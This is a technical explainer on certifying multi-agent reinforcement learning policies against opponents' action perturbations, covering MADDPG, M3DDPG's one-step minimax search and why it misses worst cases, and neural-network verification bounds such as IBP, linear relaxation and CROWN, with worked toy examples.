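# Certified robustness for multi-agent reinforcement learning policies using neural network verification bounds

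## What does it mean to certify a policy against other agents?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, vehicles or game characters, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Because that reward also depends on what the other agents do, a policy that does well with the partners and rivals it met in training can do badly when they behave differently. Testing it against a few new agents shows only how it does against those few. Certified robustness aims to prove that some measure of the agent's prospects stays above a stated value for every action the others might take within a stated range. The tools come from neural network verification, which researchers first developed for classifiers. Sun, Kim and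 How (2021) brought them into multi-agent training in *ROMAX*, and believed they were the first to do so.

A common test case in the field is *Simple Tag*, Farama's maintained version of a game that OpenAI released in 2017. Three slow predators chase one faster prey across a flat map with two round obstacles. Each time a predator collides with the prey, the predators gain 10 points and the prey loses 10. The prey also loses points for leaving the map, since it could otherwise just keep running away. The game stops after 25 steps.

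At every step the prey receives 14 numbers that give its own velocity and position, and the positions of the obstacles and predators relative to itself. Each predator receives 16, and the extra two give the prey's velocity. In the continuous form of the game, an action is five numbers, one for staying put and one for a push in each of four directions. According to Farama's *MPE*, the manual for this family of games, each push lies between 0 and 1 and opposite pushes combine, so 0.9 to the right and 0.2 to the left give a net push of 0.7 to the right.

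### The game in formal terms

The standard model for this situation is a Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, each agent's actions and reward function, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. At each step all agents act at once, and their combined choice is called the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine the probability of each next state and the reward each agent gets. Earlier history has no further effect, which is why the game is called "Markov". The game is partially observable if agents receive only their own observations and not the full state.

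Write $o_i$ for what agent $i$ observes and $\mu_i$ for its policy, so that its action is $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A small change in $\gamma$ can greatly change how much later rewards count. A 10-point collision twenty steps ahead counts for about 3.6 points in the prey's current return if $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 8.2 points if $\gamma = 0.99$.

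The remaining definition is the action-value $Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i})$, where the subscript $-i$ means "all agents except $i$". It is the return agent $i$ can expect if the agents jointly observe $o$, agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, the others take actions $a_{-i}$, and all agents follow their policies from then on. Suppose the prey is about to run left between an obstacle and a predator. The action-value of that move is high if the predator is pushing right at that moment and low if it is pushing left, even though the prey's action is the same.

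Learning such values is hard when all the agents are learning at once. For example, the prey may learn that dodging left around an obstacle works. The predators then learn to guard that side, and the same dodge from the same position now ends in a collision. The rules of the game are the same, but from the prey's point of view the environment has changed, because the next state depends partly on the other agents' policies. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity a central problem of the field. It also makes old data misleading, because training on a stored record of a successful dodge reinforces a move that no longer works.

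### Training with a centralised critic

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) addresses the problem by giving the learner every agent's actions as input during training. Once those actions are known, the probability of the next state does not depend on the policies that produced them, so the learner's environment stays stable even as the policies change. Agents cannot use this information during play, since the prey cannot know what the predators are about to do, but in a simulator the training program has all of it. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and the paper's algorithm is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient).

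MADDPG gives each agent two neural networks, an actor and a centralised critic. The actor is the policy, and the prey's actor takes 14 numbers as input and outputs 5. The prey's critic estimates the prey's action-value from the observations and actions of all four agents. In the current version of tag, this critic takes 82 numbers as input (62 for observations and 20 for actions) and outputs one. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards may conflict.

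To fit the critic, the training program stores every step of play in a buffer and later draws records from it at random. For each record it computes a target,

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(o', a_1', \ldots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')$$

and adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared difference between $y$ and the critic's output for the recorded observations and actions. The first term of the target is the reward that agent $i$ actually received. The second is an estimate of everything after that, which comes from slowly updated copies of the critic and the policies (marked with primes) applied to the next observations $o'$. Say a predator has just hit the prey, so the reward is −10, and the copy of the critic puts the prospects from the next position at −4. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the target is −13.8. If the critic's output was −9, training moves it down. Part of the target is thus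 real reward and part is the critic's own earlier guess.

The critic then steers the actor. The program computes how the critic's output would change if the prey pushed slightly more in one direction or another, and how the actor's weights would have to change to produce that push. Multiplying the two gives the direction in which to adjust the actor:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i})\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\big]$$

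where $\theta_i$ stands for the actor's weights and $J$ for the agent's expected return. The prey's policy therefore improves only by the critic's measure, and the predators' actions enter the calculation as constants, taken from the record.

After training, only the actors are used, not the critic, and the prey chooses its actions from its own 14 numbers. In tag, MADDPG did better than the single-agent method DDPG. Lowe and colleagues counted 16.1 collisions per episode when MADDPG predators chased DDPG prey, and 10.3 when DDPG predators chased MADDPG prey.

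Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but adds that the centralised critic has spread widely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, still presents MADDPG as a prominent algorithm. The kind of certificate at issue here needs a critic like MADDPG's, which takes every agent's action as an input. In the survey's account, MAPPO's critic takes in the global state and the reward but not the other agents' actions, so one cannot vary those actions in the critic to see what happens if a predator pushes the other way.

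### The set of actions to guard against

A centralised critic steadies training but does not make the resulting policy robust. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, point out that policies trained this way can still be brittle, and that their performance can drop drastically when opponents change strategy at test time. The other agents do not have to be hostile. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several ways teammates' actions depart from what an agent learned to expect in training, from occasional random moves to policies deliberately trained to ruin the team's reward.

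Li and colleagues used minimax training, which trains each agent as if all the others, including its teammates, were acting against it. "Opponent" therefore means any agent other than the one in training. In a game with three predators and one prey, the prey's opponents are the three predators. A predator's opponents are the prey and the other two predators, whose actions may also change.

Some limit on the opponents is necessary, because a policy that prepares for every conceivable action may have nothing left to hope for. Sun and colleagues draw the limit around what the opponents would currently do. Their perturbation set contains every combination of opponent actions within a distance ε of the actions that the opponents' present policies choose:

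$$\mathcal{B}_{-i} = \{\, a_{-i} : \lVert a_{-i} - \mu_{-i}(o_{-i}) \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

This is an $\ell_p$ ball, where $p$ determines how distance is measured. If $p$ is infinity, each number in each opponent's action may change by up to ε independently of the rest. If $p$ is 2, ε limits the straight-line distance for all opponents combined, so the more one predator departs from its expected action, the less the other two may depart from theirs.

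Suppose $p$ is infinity and ε is 0.1, the largest value that Sun and colleagues list among their settings. In Farama's encoding of tag, a predator about to push right at 0.7 and left at 0.2 could instead push right at 0.6 and left at 0.3. This would cut its net push to the right from 0.5 to 0.3 but could not reverse its direction. All three predators may shift at once, in whatever combination hurts the prey most. Some points in the ball may not be legal moves, such as a push of 1.05. The proof remains valid if they are included, though the result can be more pessimistic than necessary.

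Two things stay fixed while the opponents' actions range over this set. One is the prey's own action $a_i$, since all agents move at once and the prey cannot react within the step. The other is the joint observation $o$: every agent is where it is, and every sensor reports what it reports. Of the critic's 82 inputs, then, 67 are constants and 15 can move. The question for the certificate is how low the critic's output can go:

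$$\min_{a_{-i} \in \mathcal{B}_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i})$$

### Attacks and certificates

Nobody can find this minimum by trying every possibility, because the set is continuous. Even a coarse grid of eleven values for each of the 15 free numbers would require about four quadrillion evaluations of the critic for a single moment of a single game. Two other approaches can bound the minimum, one from above and the other from below.

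An attack searches the set for opponent actions that lower the critic's output and returns the lowest value it finds. Because those actions belong to the set, this value is an upper bound on the true minimum. The true minimum may be lower, since even a thorough search can miss a worse combination of actions. The method of Li and colleagues takes a single step in the direction that lowers the critic's output fastest, and Sun and colleagues object that this can give only an upper bound.

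A certificate is a number together with a proof that the critic's output cannot fall below it anywhere in the set. The number is therefore a lower bound on the minimum, and the proof does not have to identify the worst opponent actions, or any specific opponent actions. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, draws the same contrast for neural networks in general and says that the theoretical lower bound is the more interesting of the two in applications and much harder to obtain.

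Suppose the critic outputs −4 for the prey if the predators act as expected. An attack finds a combination of shifts that lowers the output to −7, and a verification method proves that it never drops below −9. The true minimum is therefore between −9 and −7. If a designer requires the output to stay above −10, the bound proves that it does. If the requirement is −6, the attack is a counterexample. A requirement of −8 is neither proved nor disproved. If the true minimum is −7.5, the proved bound is 1.5 too low, and this difference is the relaxation gap.

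(Readers who go to the verification literature will often find the directions reversed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), for example, speaks of adversarial training as minimising a lower bound and certified training as minimising an upper bound. The quantity there is a loss, where high is bad. For an action-value, low is bad, and the signs flip.)

Complete verifiers can close the gap by computing the exact minimum, given enough time. But the problem is NP-complete, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and Sun and colleagues need an answer every time they update a policy. They therefore use an incomplete verifier, which needs less computation and proves a lower bound that may not be tight. The survey *SoK* (2020) explains that when an incomplete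 verifier cannot confirm a property, an attack does not necessarily exist, because the property may hold and the bound may be too loose to show it.

### What exactly has been certified

A certificate for the prey guarantees that the critic's output is at least $L$ for every combination of predator actions in the perturbation set, given a fixed joint observation, prey action, ε, $p$ and set of critic weights. If any of these change, the certificate no longer applies. The next position on the map therefore needs a new certificate, as does the same position after more training, because training changes the critic's weights and moves the centre of the ball as the predators' policies change.

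The certified quantity is the output of the critic, a learned network meant to approximate the prey's expected return. The proof covers only what the network computes, so it would be equally valid if the critic estimated the return badly. Certifying an image classifier verifies the network that will be deployed and guarantees that its label will not change. Here the verified network is the critic, which is discarded after training, while the actor that continues to control the prey enters the certificate only through the one action it chose.

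Other certificates in reinforcement learning guarantee different things. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) certifies the actions that a team's policies choose in each state, and from these derives a lower bound on the team's reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds the expected utility of an agent's cumulative reward when an adversary tampers with its observations. The certificate for the prey holds those observations constant.

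## Why can gradient search miss the worst opponent response?

Before certificates, researchers usually looked for the worst opponent actions by following the critic's gradient downhill. Li and colleagues built M3DDPG (minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) on this idea. It needs little more computation than MADDPG, and its policies beat MADDPG's in direct play, but the search can miss the response that would hurt the agent most.

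### Training for the worst case

M3DDPG uses minimax training, an idea that Littman brought from game theory into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. For agent $i$ the objective is

$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}^0,\ldots,a_{-i}^T}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r_i(s^t,a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\Big],\qquad a_i^t=\mu_i(o_i^t)$$

where $s^t$ is the state at step $t$. (Strictly this is a maximin problem, because the agent maximises a gain, but Li and colleagues keep the customary name.) The opponents in this formula can plan ahead, since each state depends on everything they did before. The predators might pass up one collision in order to trap the prey against an obstacle and hit it several times. The objective thus covers persistent deviation, in which opponents depart from their expected actions at every step of the episode.

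An ordinary action-value does not measure this, because it assumes that all agents follow their policies after the current step. Li and colleagues therefore define a different one:

$$Q_{M,i}(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{-i}} Q_{M,i}\big(s',\mu_i(o'_i),a'_{-i}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the reward for the current joint action, whatever that action is. The second is the value of the next state if the opponents then take their most harmful actions. Because $Q_M$ appears again on the right-hand side, that value accounts for such actions at every later step.

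The critic learns $Q_M$ from stored records, much as in MADDPG. In the earlier example, where a predator has just hit the prey, MADDPG's target was −13.8. If the worst predator actions in the next position would lower the output of the critic's copy from −4 to −7.5, the minimax target is about −17.1. The actor's update changes in the same way:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i} Q_{M,i}(o,a_i,a^*_{-i})\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\big],\qquad a^*_{-i}=\arg\min_{a_{-i}} Q_{M,i}(o,a_i,a_{-i})$$

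The prey now learns which way to move assuming the predators take the actions that are worst for it, whereas MADDPG would use their recorded actions.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a single-agent version of the recursion, where an adversary disturbs the agent's own actions. They proved that repeating the recursion converges to the expected return against the worst adversary, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. But the proof assumes that every round finds the exact minimum, which Li and colleagues call computationally intractable for a neural critic with continuous actions.

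### One gradient step

M3DDPG puts an approximation in place of the exact minimum. It treats the critic as a linear function near the opponents' expected actions, and shifts each opponent's action in the direction that lowers this linear function fastest:

$$a_j^* = a_j + \delta_j,\qquad \delta_j = -\alpha_j\,\nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(o,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the step size. When computing the critic's target, the step starts from the actions chosen by the slowly updated copies of the policies. When updating the actor, it starts from the recorded actions. Each search takes one extra gradient computation. Li and colleagues took the idea from adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from images altered by a similar step to mislead it.

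With $\alpha = 0$ the algorithm is MADDPG again. A very small step changes little, while a large one goes beyond the region where the linear approximation is any good, and the agents may then fail to learn. A fixed $\alpha$ also turned out to make training unstable, because the size of the gradients changes as the critic learns. Li and colleagues therefore offer a version that fixes the length of the step. With $g$ for the gradient, it is

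$$\delta_j = -\alpha_j\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

This generally worked, though some hard environments still gave unstable training. They suspected that the size of the actions was to blame, since it can vary drastically within one episode and a shift of fixed length can overwhelm a small action. A third version makes the shift proportional to the action:

$$\delta_j = -\alpha_j\,\lVert a_j\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

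In their experiments, they chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They write that ideally only competitors' actions would need such shifts, but adding smaller shifts to teammates' actions improved the policies further.

Li and colleagues' objective does not restrict the opponents to a perturbation set, so in practice only the step size limits how far their actions move. Sun and colleagues add such a set, $\mathcal{B}_{-i}$, when they restate the problem, and report that M3DDPG's performance depends heavily on the step size, which is hard to tune.

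### A critic with two low points

Suppose that everything in the critic's input is fixed except one predator's net sideways push $b$, which runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Let the prey's critic be

$$Q(b) = 2 - 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(b+1) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(-b-0.5) + \mathrm{relu}(b+0.5)$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks consist of units of this kind, so the formula is a very small network. Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a peak at $b=-0.5$:

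| Predator's push $b$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's output $Q(b)$ | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The predator's policy is to stay put, so the search starts at $b=0$, where the output is 1 and the slope is −0.5. The output falls as $b$ increases, and a step of length 1 therefore goes to $b=1$ and finds 0.5. The true minimum is 0, at $b=-1$. From the starting point it lies behind a hill: if the predator pushes gently to the left, the prey's prospects improve at first, and they collapse only when it pushes hard. (A step of length 1 requires $\alpha=2$ in the basic version and $\alpha=1$ in the fixed-length one. The third version would not move at all, because the expected action has size zero.)

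The search goes wrong because a gradient describes the critic only near the point where it is computed. Over a short enough distance, this doesn't matter. If the predator could change its push by at most 0.1, the critic would be a straight line over the whole range, and one step would find the exact minimum of 0.95. Errors appear when the range contains a bend. From an expected push of −0.45, the search steps 0.1 to the right and finds 1.175, but a step of 0.1 to the left would give a lower value, 1.125. With the small values of $\alpha$ that Li and colleagues used, the one-step search may therefore often miss by only a little. How often it misses by more depends on how sharply a trained critic bends.

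Gradient search can miss the worst opponent response because a trained critic can have several local optima. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, plotted learned action-values against the action in single-agent tasks, including a pendulum and a hopping robot for which certain ranges of action are unsafe. The plots show several separate peaks, and an actor trained by gradient ascent settled on one of the lower ones. Those agents were searching for their own best action, but a search for the opponent action that is worst for the agent can get stuck in local minima in the same way. Gradient methods usually cope with local optima when they adjust a network's weights, because with so many weights there is often a way out of a poor one. Jain and colleagues argue that one cannot count on this for actions, since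 the task's rewards determine the shape of the action-value landscape.

### What a missed minimum does to training

The value 0.5 in the example is only an upper bound on the minimum. If a designer required the prey's value to stay above 0.3, the search would find no violation, even though a hard push to the left would violate the requirement.

Training on such a bound can also favour the wrong action. Suppose the prey can dodge up or down. The critic in the example applies to dodging up, for which the search returns 0.5 but the true worst case is 0. For dodging down, suppose the search returns 0.4 and the true worst case is 0.3. Dodging down is safer, but training on the search results favours dodging up. Sun and colleagues make the general point that raising an upper bound on the worst case need not raise the worst case itself. Training may even tend to favour actions like dodging up, because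 an action looks better than it is when the search misses its weakness.

The errors also build up through the recursion, because each target contains the result of a search in the next state. In a 25-step game with $\gamma=0.95$, if every search result is 0.5 too high, the value for the first step is about 6.7 too high, which is two-thirds of the penalty for a collision in tag.

Research on image classifiers, the field from which M3DDPG's single step comes, has documented a severe form of this problem. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a classifier against a one-step attack and tested it against a ten-step one. Within one pass through the training data, its accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted the one-step attack. Nothing in the training loop revealed the collapse, and accuracy on unaltered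 images rose. When Pan tracked the collapse more closely, the direction of the one-step attack had become unrelated to that of the ten-step attack, so the classifier was in effect training on harmless images. *SORA* (2026) reviews several groups of the many proposed remedies, including random starting points and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's remedy is to reset the network to a running average of its past weights whenever its accuracy under the stronger attack drops.

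The classifier results show that success against a one-step search is weak evidence of success against a stronger one. They do not show that M3DDPG collapses in the same way, because a classifier's weights are trained directly to defeat the attack. In M3DDPG, only the actor is trained to raise the value that the search returns, while the critic is trained to fit a target.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the single gradient step, an M3DDPG agent "can only explore locally worst situation" during training and may still behave badly when test opponents use drastically different strategies. They left spending more computation on the minimisation to future work.

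### Searching harder

The obvious improvement is to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the action back into the permitted range if needed. This search can follow a curved critic and is less likely to jump over a narrow dip. It doesn't change the result in the example, because descent leads right from every point between $b=-0.5$ and $b=1$. The search moves to $b=1$ and stays there, however many steps it takes.

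Restarting from random points works better. A quarter of the range lies to the left of the peak, and a search that starts there reaches the true minimum. Ten random starts would all miss it only about 6% of the time, but we can calculate that figure only because we know where the peak is. With an unfamiliar critic, ten searches could all end at 0.5 even if the true minimum were much lower, in a dip so narrow that no search started near it. Proving that 0.5 is the minimum would therefore require covering the points that no search evaluated.

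Gradient search also becomes less likely to find the worst response as the number of free inputs grows. The predators in tag have 15 between them. If the critic were the sum of 15 functions like the one above, one for each input, a search from a random start would reach the true minimum only if all 15 inputs began to the left of their peaks, which happens about once in a billion tries.

More searching also slows training, because each search becomes a loop inside the training loop. M3DDPG searches twice for each agent in every round of updates, once for the critic's target and once for the actor. With four agents and one gradient step per search, each round takes eight gradient computations. Twenty steps per search would raise that to 160, and running each search from ten starting points would raise it to 1,600. Li and colleagues judged that an inner loop needs too much computation for practical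 use, and Sun and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive.

The search lengthened training for Nie and colleagues, who used 15 to 20 gradient steps per search in a single-agent setting. On a simulated two-legged walker, training with TD3, a successor to DDPG, took 1.87 hours without the search and 5.41 hours with it, for the same number of training steps. Their agent needed only about half of those training steps to match ordinary TD3 in undisturbed play, which took 2.70 hours. Most of the extra time went into the gradient steps, which are hard to run in parallel because each depends on the one before. The convergence proof does not extend to this practical version, which only approximates the minimum.

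Training a second network to produce harmful actions takes less computation than searching from scratch at every update. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains such a network for a single agent facing disturbances. But the adversary network also learns by following the critic's gradient, so it too can settle in a local minimum that isn't the worst case.

*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) drops the adversary network and evaluates the critic at every corner of the adversary's range of actions in parallel. A simulated hopping robot's actions consist of three numbers, so there are eight corners. The method took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 6.54 seconds with an adversary network updated as often as the agent, and the policies were about equally robust.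 In the example critic, the corners are $b=-1$ and $b=1$, so the method would find the true minimum.

Checking only the corners of the allowed range does not, in general, guarantee finding the worst response. Kim and Shibuya argue that near the worst action the critic is approximately linear or convex (bowl-shaped), and that in both cases the minimum lies at a corner. This is true of linear functions, but a convex function can have its minimum inside the range, as $b^2$ does at 0 on the range from −1 to 1. The number of corners also doubles with every free input. The 15 inputs in tag give 32,768 corners, so checking them all for a batch of 1,024 records, the size that Sun and colleagues use, would require over 33 million evaluations of the critic.

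Other work divides the space to be searched. Jain and colleagues train a series of actors, each on a version of the critic that flattens everything worse than the best action found so far. If the method were flipped to look for a minimum and applied to the example after a search had found 0.5, it would lower everything above 0.5 to a plateau at that value and leave a single dip, between $b=-1$ and $b=-0.8$. Gradient search has no slope to follow on a plateau, so they train another network to approximate the flattened critic with a smoother surface. In cooperative multi-agent learning, *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) sorts the possible policies of a hostile teammate by how much they would reduce the team's reward, and searches for the worst policy in each class. Smaller regions give a gradient search fewer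 places to get stuck, though Kazari and Dán acknowledge that it can still get stuck within one.

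## How is a guaranteed lower bound on the critic's value computed?

Verification methods cover the whole perturbation set at once, unlike a gradient search. They follow a range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of possible outputs. Where they can't compute the output range exactly, they make it too wide, so its low end is a guaranteed lower bound. How far this bound falls below the true minimum depends on the method. For the example critic, whose true minimum is 0, the method that needs the least computation gives a bound of −3, and the most thorough gives 0.

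### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Each ReLU neuron in a critic takes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z$, and outputs $\mathrm{relu}(z)$. If $z$ is positive, the neuron is active and outputs $z$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If we knew which neurons were active throughout a box of inputs, the critic would be a linear function on that box, and its minimum would be easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the output.

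But the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron. Sun and colleagues list a width of 64 for their networks, so a critic with two hidden layers would have 128 hidden neurons and up to $2^{128}$ patterns, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Many of these never occur, but working out which ones do is part of the difficulty.

There is probably no clever way around this in general, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Edoardo Manino turned such puzzles into networks for a yearly contest of verification tools, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. His networks have two outputs, but a similar construction works with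 one. Let every $x_i$ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and let

$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{conditions}} \mathrm{relu}(1 - \text{number of true parts}) + \sum_i \big(x_i - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i-1)\big)$$

For the condition above, the first sum contains $\mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3)$, which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. Each term of the second sum is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, which penalises values between true and false. The minimum of $f$ is therefore 0 if the puzzle has a solution and more than 0 if it has none. Finding exact minima of ReLU networks is NP-hard because a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for either problem.

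NP-hardness concerns the worst case. In the 2025 contest, three tools solved all 100 of Manino's instances, which had up to 100 variables, while another leading tool solved 59. An exact answer for a particular critic may therefore be practical to compute.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write the rule in terms of the midpoint and half-width of each range. If the outputs of one layer lie between $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, and the next layer has weights $W$ and constants $c$, then the inputs to its neurons lie between

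$$\underline{z} = W\,\frac{\overline{h}+\underline{h}}{2} - |W|\,\frac{\overline{h}-\underline{h}}{2} + c \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{z} = W\,\frac{\overline{h}+\underline{h}}{2} + |W|\,\frac{\overline{h}-\underline{h}}{2} + c$$

where $|W|$ contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the outputs lie between $\mathrm{relu}(\underline{z})$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\overline{z})$, and the procedure moves on to the next layer.

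The example critic was

$$Q(b) = 2 - 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(b+1) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(-b-0.5) + \mathrm{relu}(b+0.5)$$

with the predator's push $b$ anywhere from −1 to 1. The midpoint of that range is 0 and its half-width is 1, which gives:

| Neuron | Input $z$ | Range of $z$ | Range of output $h$ | Weight in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b+1$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | $-b-0.5$ | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −4 |
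| 3 | $b+0.5$ | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1 |

For the lower bound, IBP takes the largest output of every neuron with a negative weight and the smallest output of every neuron with a positive one:

$$Q \ge 2 - 1.5\times 2 - 4\times 0.5 + 1\times 0 = 2 - 3 - 2 + 0 = -3$$

The bound is valid but very pessimistic. Neuron 1 outputs 2 only if the predator pushes fully right, and neuron 2 outputs 0.5 only if the predator pushes fully left. IBP does not track that both neurons depend on the same push, so it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together.

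When the perturbation set is a ball with a shared budget ($p=2$), the method changes only in the first layer, where the half-width of each neuron's range becomes ε times the Euclidean norm of its weight vector.

### Enclosing a neuron in a triangle

A better bound has to keep the link between a neuron's input and its output. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing the bent graph of the ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Then its output $h$ satisfies

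$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge z,\qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The two lower lines follow the ReLU's two linear pieces, and the upper line connects its values at the ends of the input range. The three lines form a triangle that contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, along with many it can't. A neuron whose input range doesn't cross zero is called stable, and it needs no triangle because the ReLU is already linear over that range.

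Replacing every unstable neuron with a triangle turns the search for the minimum into a linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved exactly by standard software. Every real behaviour of the critic satisfies the constraints, so the programme's minimum cannot be higher than the true one. Sun and colleagues define their relaxed critic this way.

In the example, neuron 1 is stable, so $h_1 = b+1$. Neuron 2 has $l=-1.5$ and $u=0.5$, and its chord gives

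$$h_2 \le \frac{0.5\,(z_2+1.5)}{2} = 0.25\,(-b-0.5+1.5) = 0.25\,(1-b)$$

The weight of neuron 2 is negative, so the programme raises $h_2$ all the way to the chord. The weight of neuron 3 is positive, so $h_3$ drops to its lower lines. What remains is a function of $b$ alone:

$$2 - 1.5(b+1) - 4\times 0.25(1-b) + \max(0,\,b+0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5b + \max(0,\,b+0.5)$$

To the left of $b=-0.5$ this equals $-0.5-0.5b$, which falls from 0 to −0.25. To the right it equals $0.5b$, which rises from −0.25 to 0.5. The triangle bound is therefore −0.25, much closer to 0 than IBP's −3.

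The relaxed minimum lies at $b=-0.5$, where the real critic peaks at 1.25. The programme reaches −0.25 by letting neuron 2 output 0.375 when its input is 0. Sun and colleagues say their method explores the "approximate globally worst situation". This fairly describes the value, which can't exceed the true minimum. But the action that minimises the relaxed critic can be harmless, or even the best one for the prey.

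### CROWN's backward pass

Large linear programmes are slow to solve, and finding good ranges for the hidden neurons would require solving up to two more for each neuron. CROWN, a method from 2018, uses only one lower and one upper line for each neuron, and finds the bound by substituting these lines backwards from the output.

At each layer the output is bounded below by a weighted sum of neuron outputs, $\sum_j A_j h_j + d$. CROWN replaces every $h_j$ with a line in $z_j$, chosen so that the sum can only get smaller. If $A_j$ is negative, it takes the chord. If $A_j$ is positive, it takes a line through the origin, $h_j \ge \alpha_j z_j$, whose slope $\alpha_j$ may be anything from 0 to 1. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with M3DDPG's step size.) Each $z_j$ is itself a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below, so CROWN writes that in, collects the terms and repeats. In the end only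 the opponents' actions are left:

$$Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}) \ \ge\ A\cdot a_{-i} + d \quad\text{for all } a_{-i}\in\mathcal{B}_{-i}$$

The lowest value of the right-hand side over the ball needs no search either. It is

$$A\cdot\mu_{-i}(o_{-i}) + d - \varepsilon\,\lVert A\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

$\lVert A\rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of $A$'s coefficients when $p$ is infinity, and the Euclidean length of $A$ when $p$ is 2.

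For the example critic, neuron 1 is exact, neuron 2 gets its chord and neuron 3 gets a lower line with slope $\alpha$:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(b) &\ge 2 - 1.5(b+1) - 4\times0.25(1-b) + \alpha(b+0.5)\\ &= 2 - 1.5b - 1.5 - 1 + b + \alpha b + 0.5\alpha\\ &= (\alpha-0.5)\,b - 0.5 + 0.5\alpha \end{aligned}$$

CROWN's usual rule is to take slope 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. Neuron 3 has $u=1.5$ and $|l|=0.5$, so $\alpha=1$, and the bound becomes $Q(b)\ge 0.5b$. Its lowest value is at $b=-1$:

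$$Q \ge 0.5\times(-1) = -0.5$$

Most of the improvement over IBP comes from combining the terms $-1.5b$, $+b$ and $+b$ into $0.5b$ before minimising, whereas IBP minimises each term separately.

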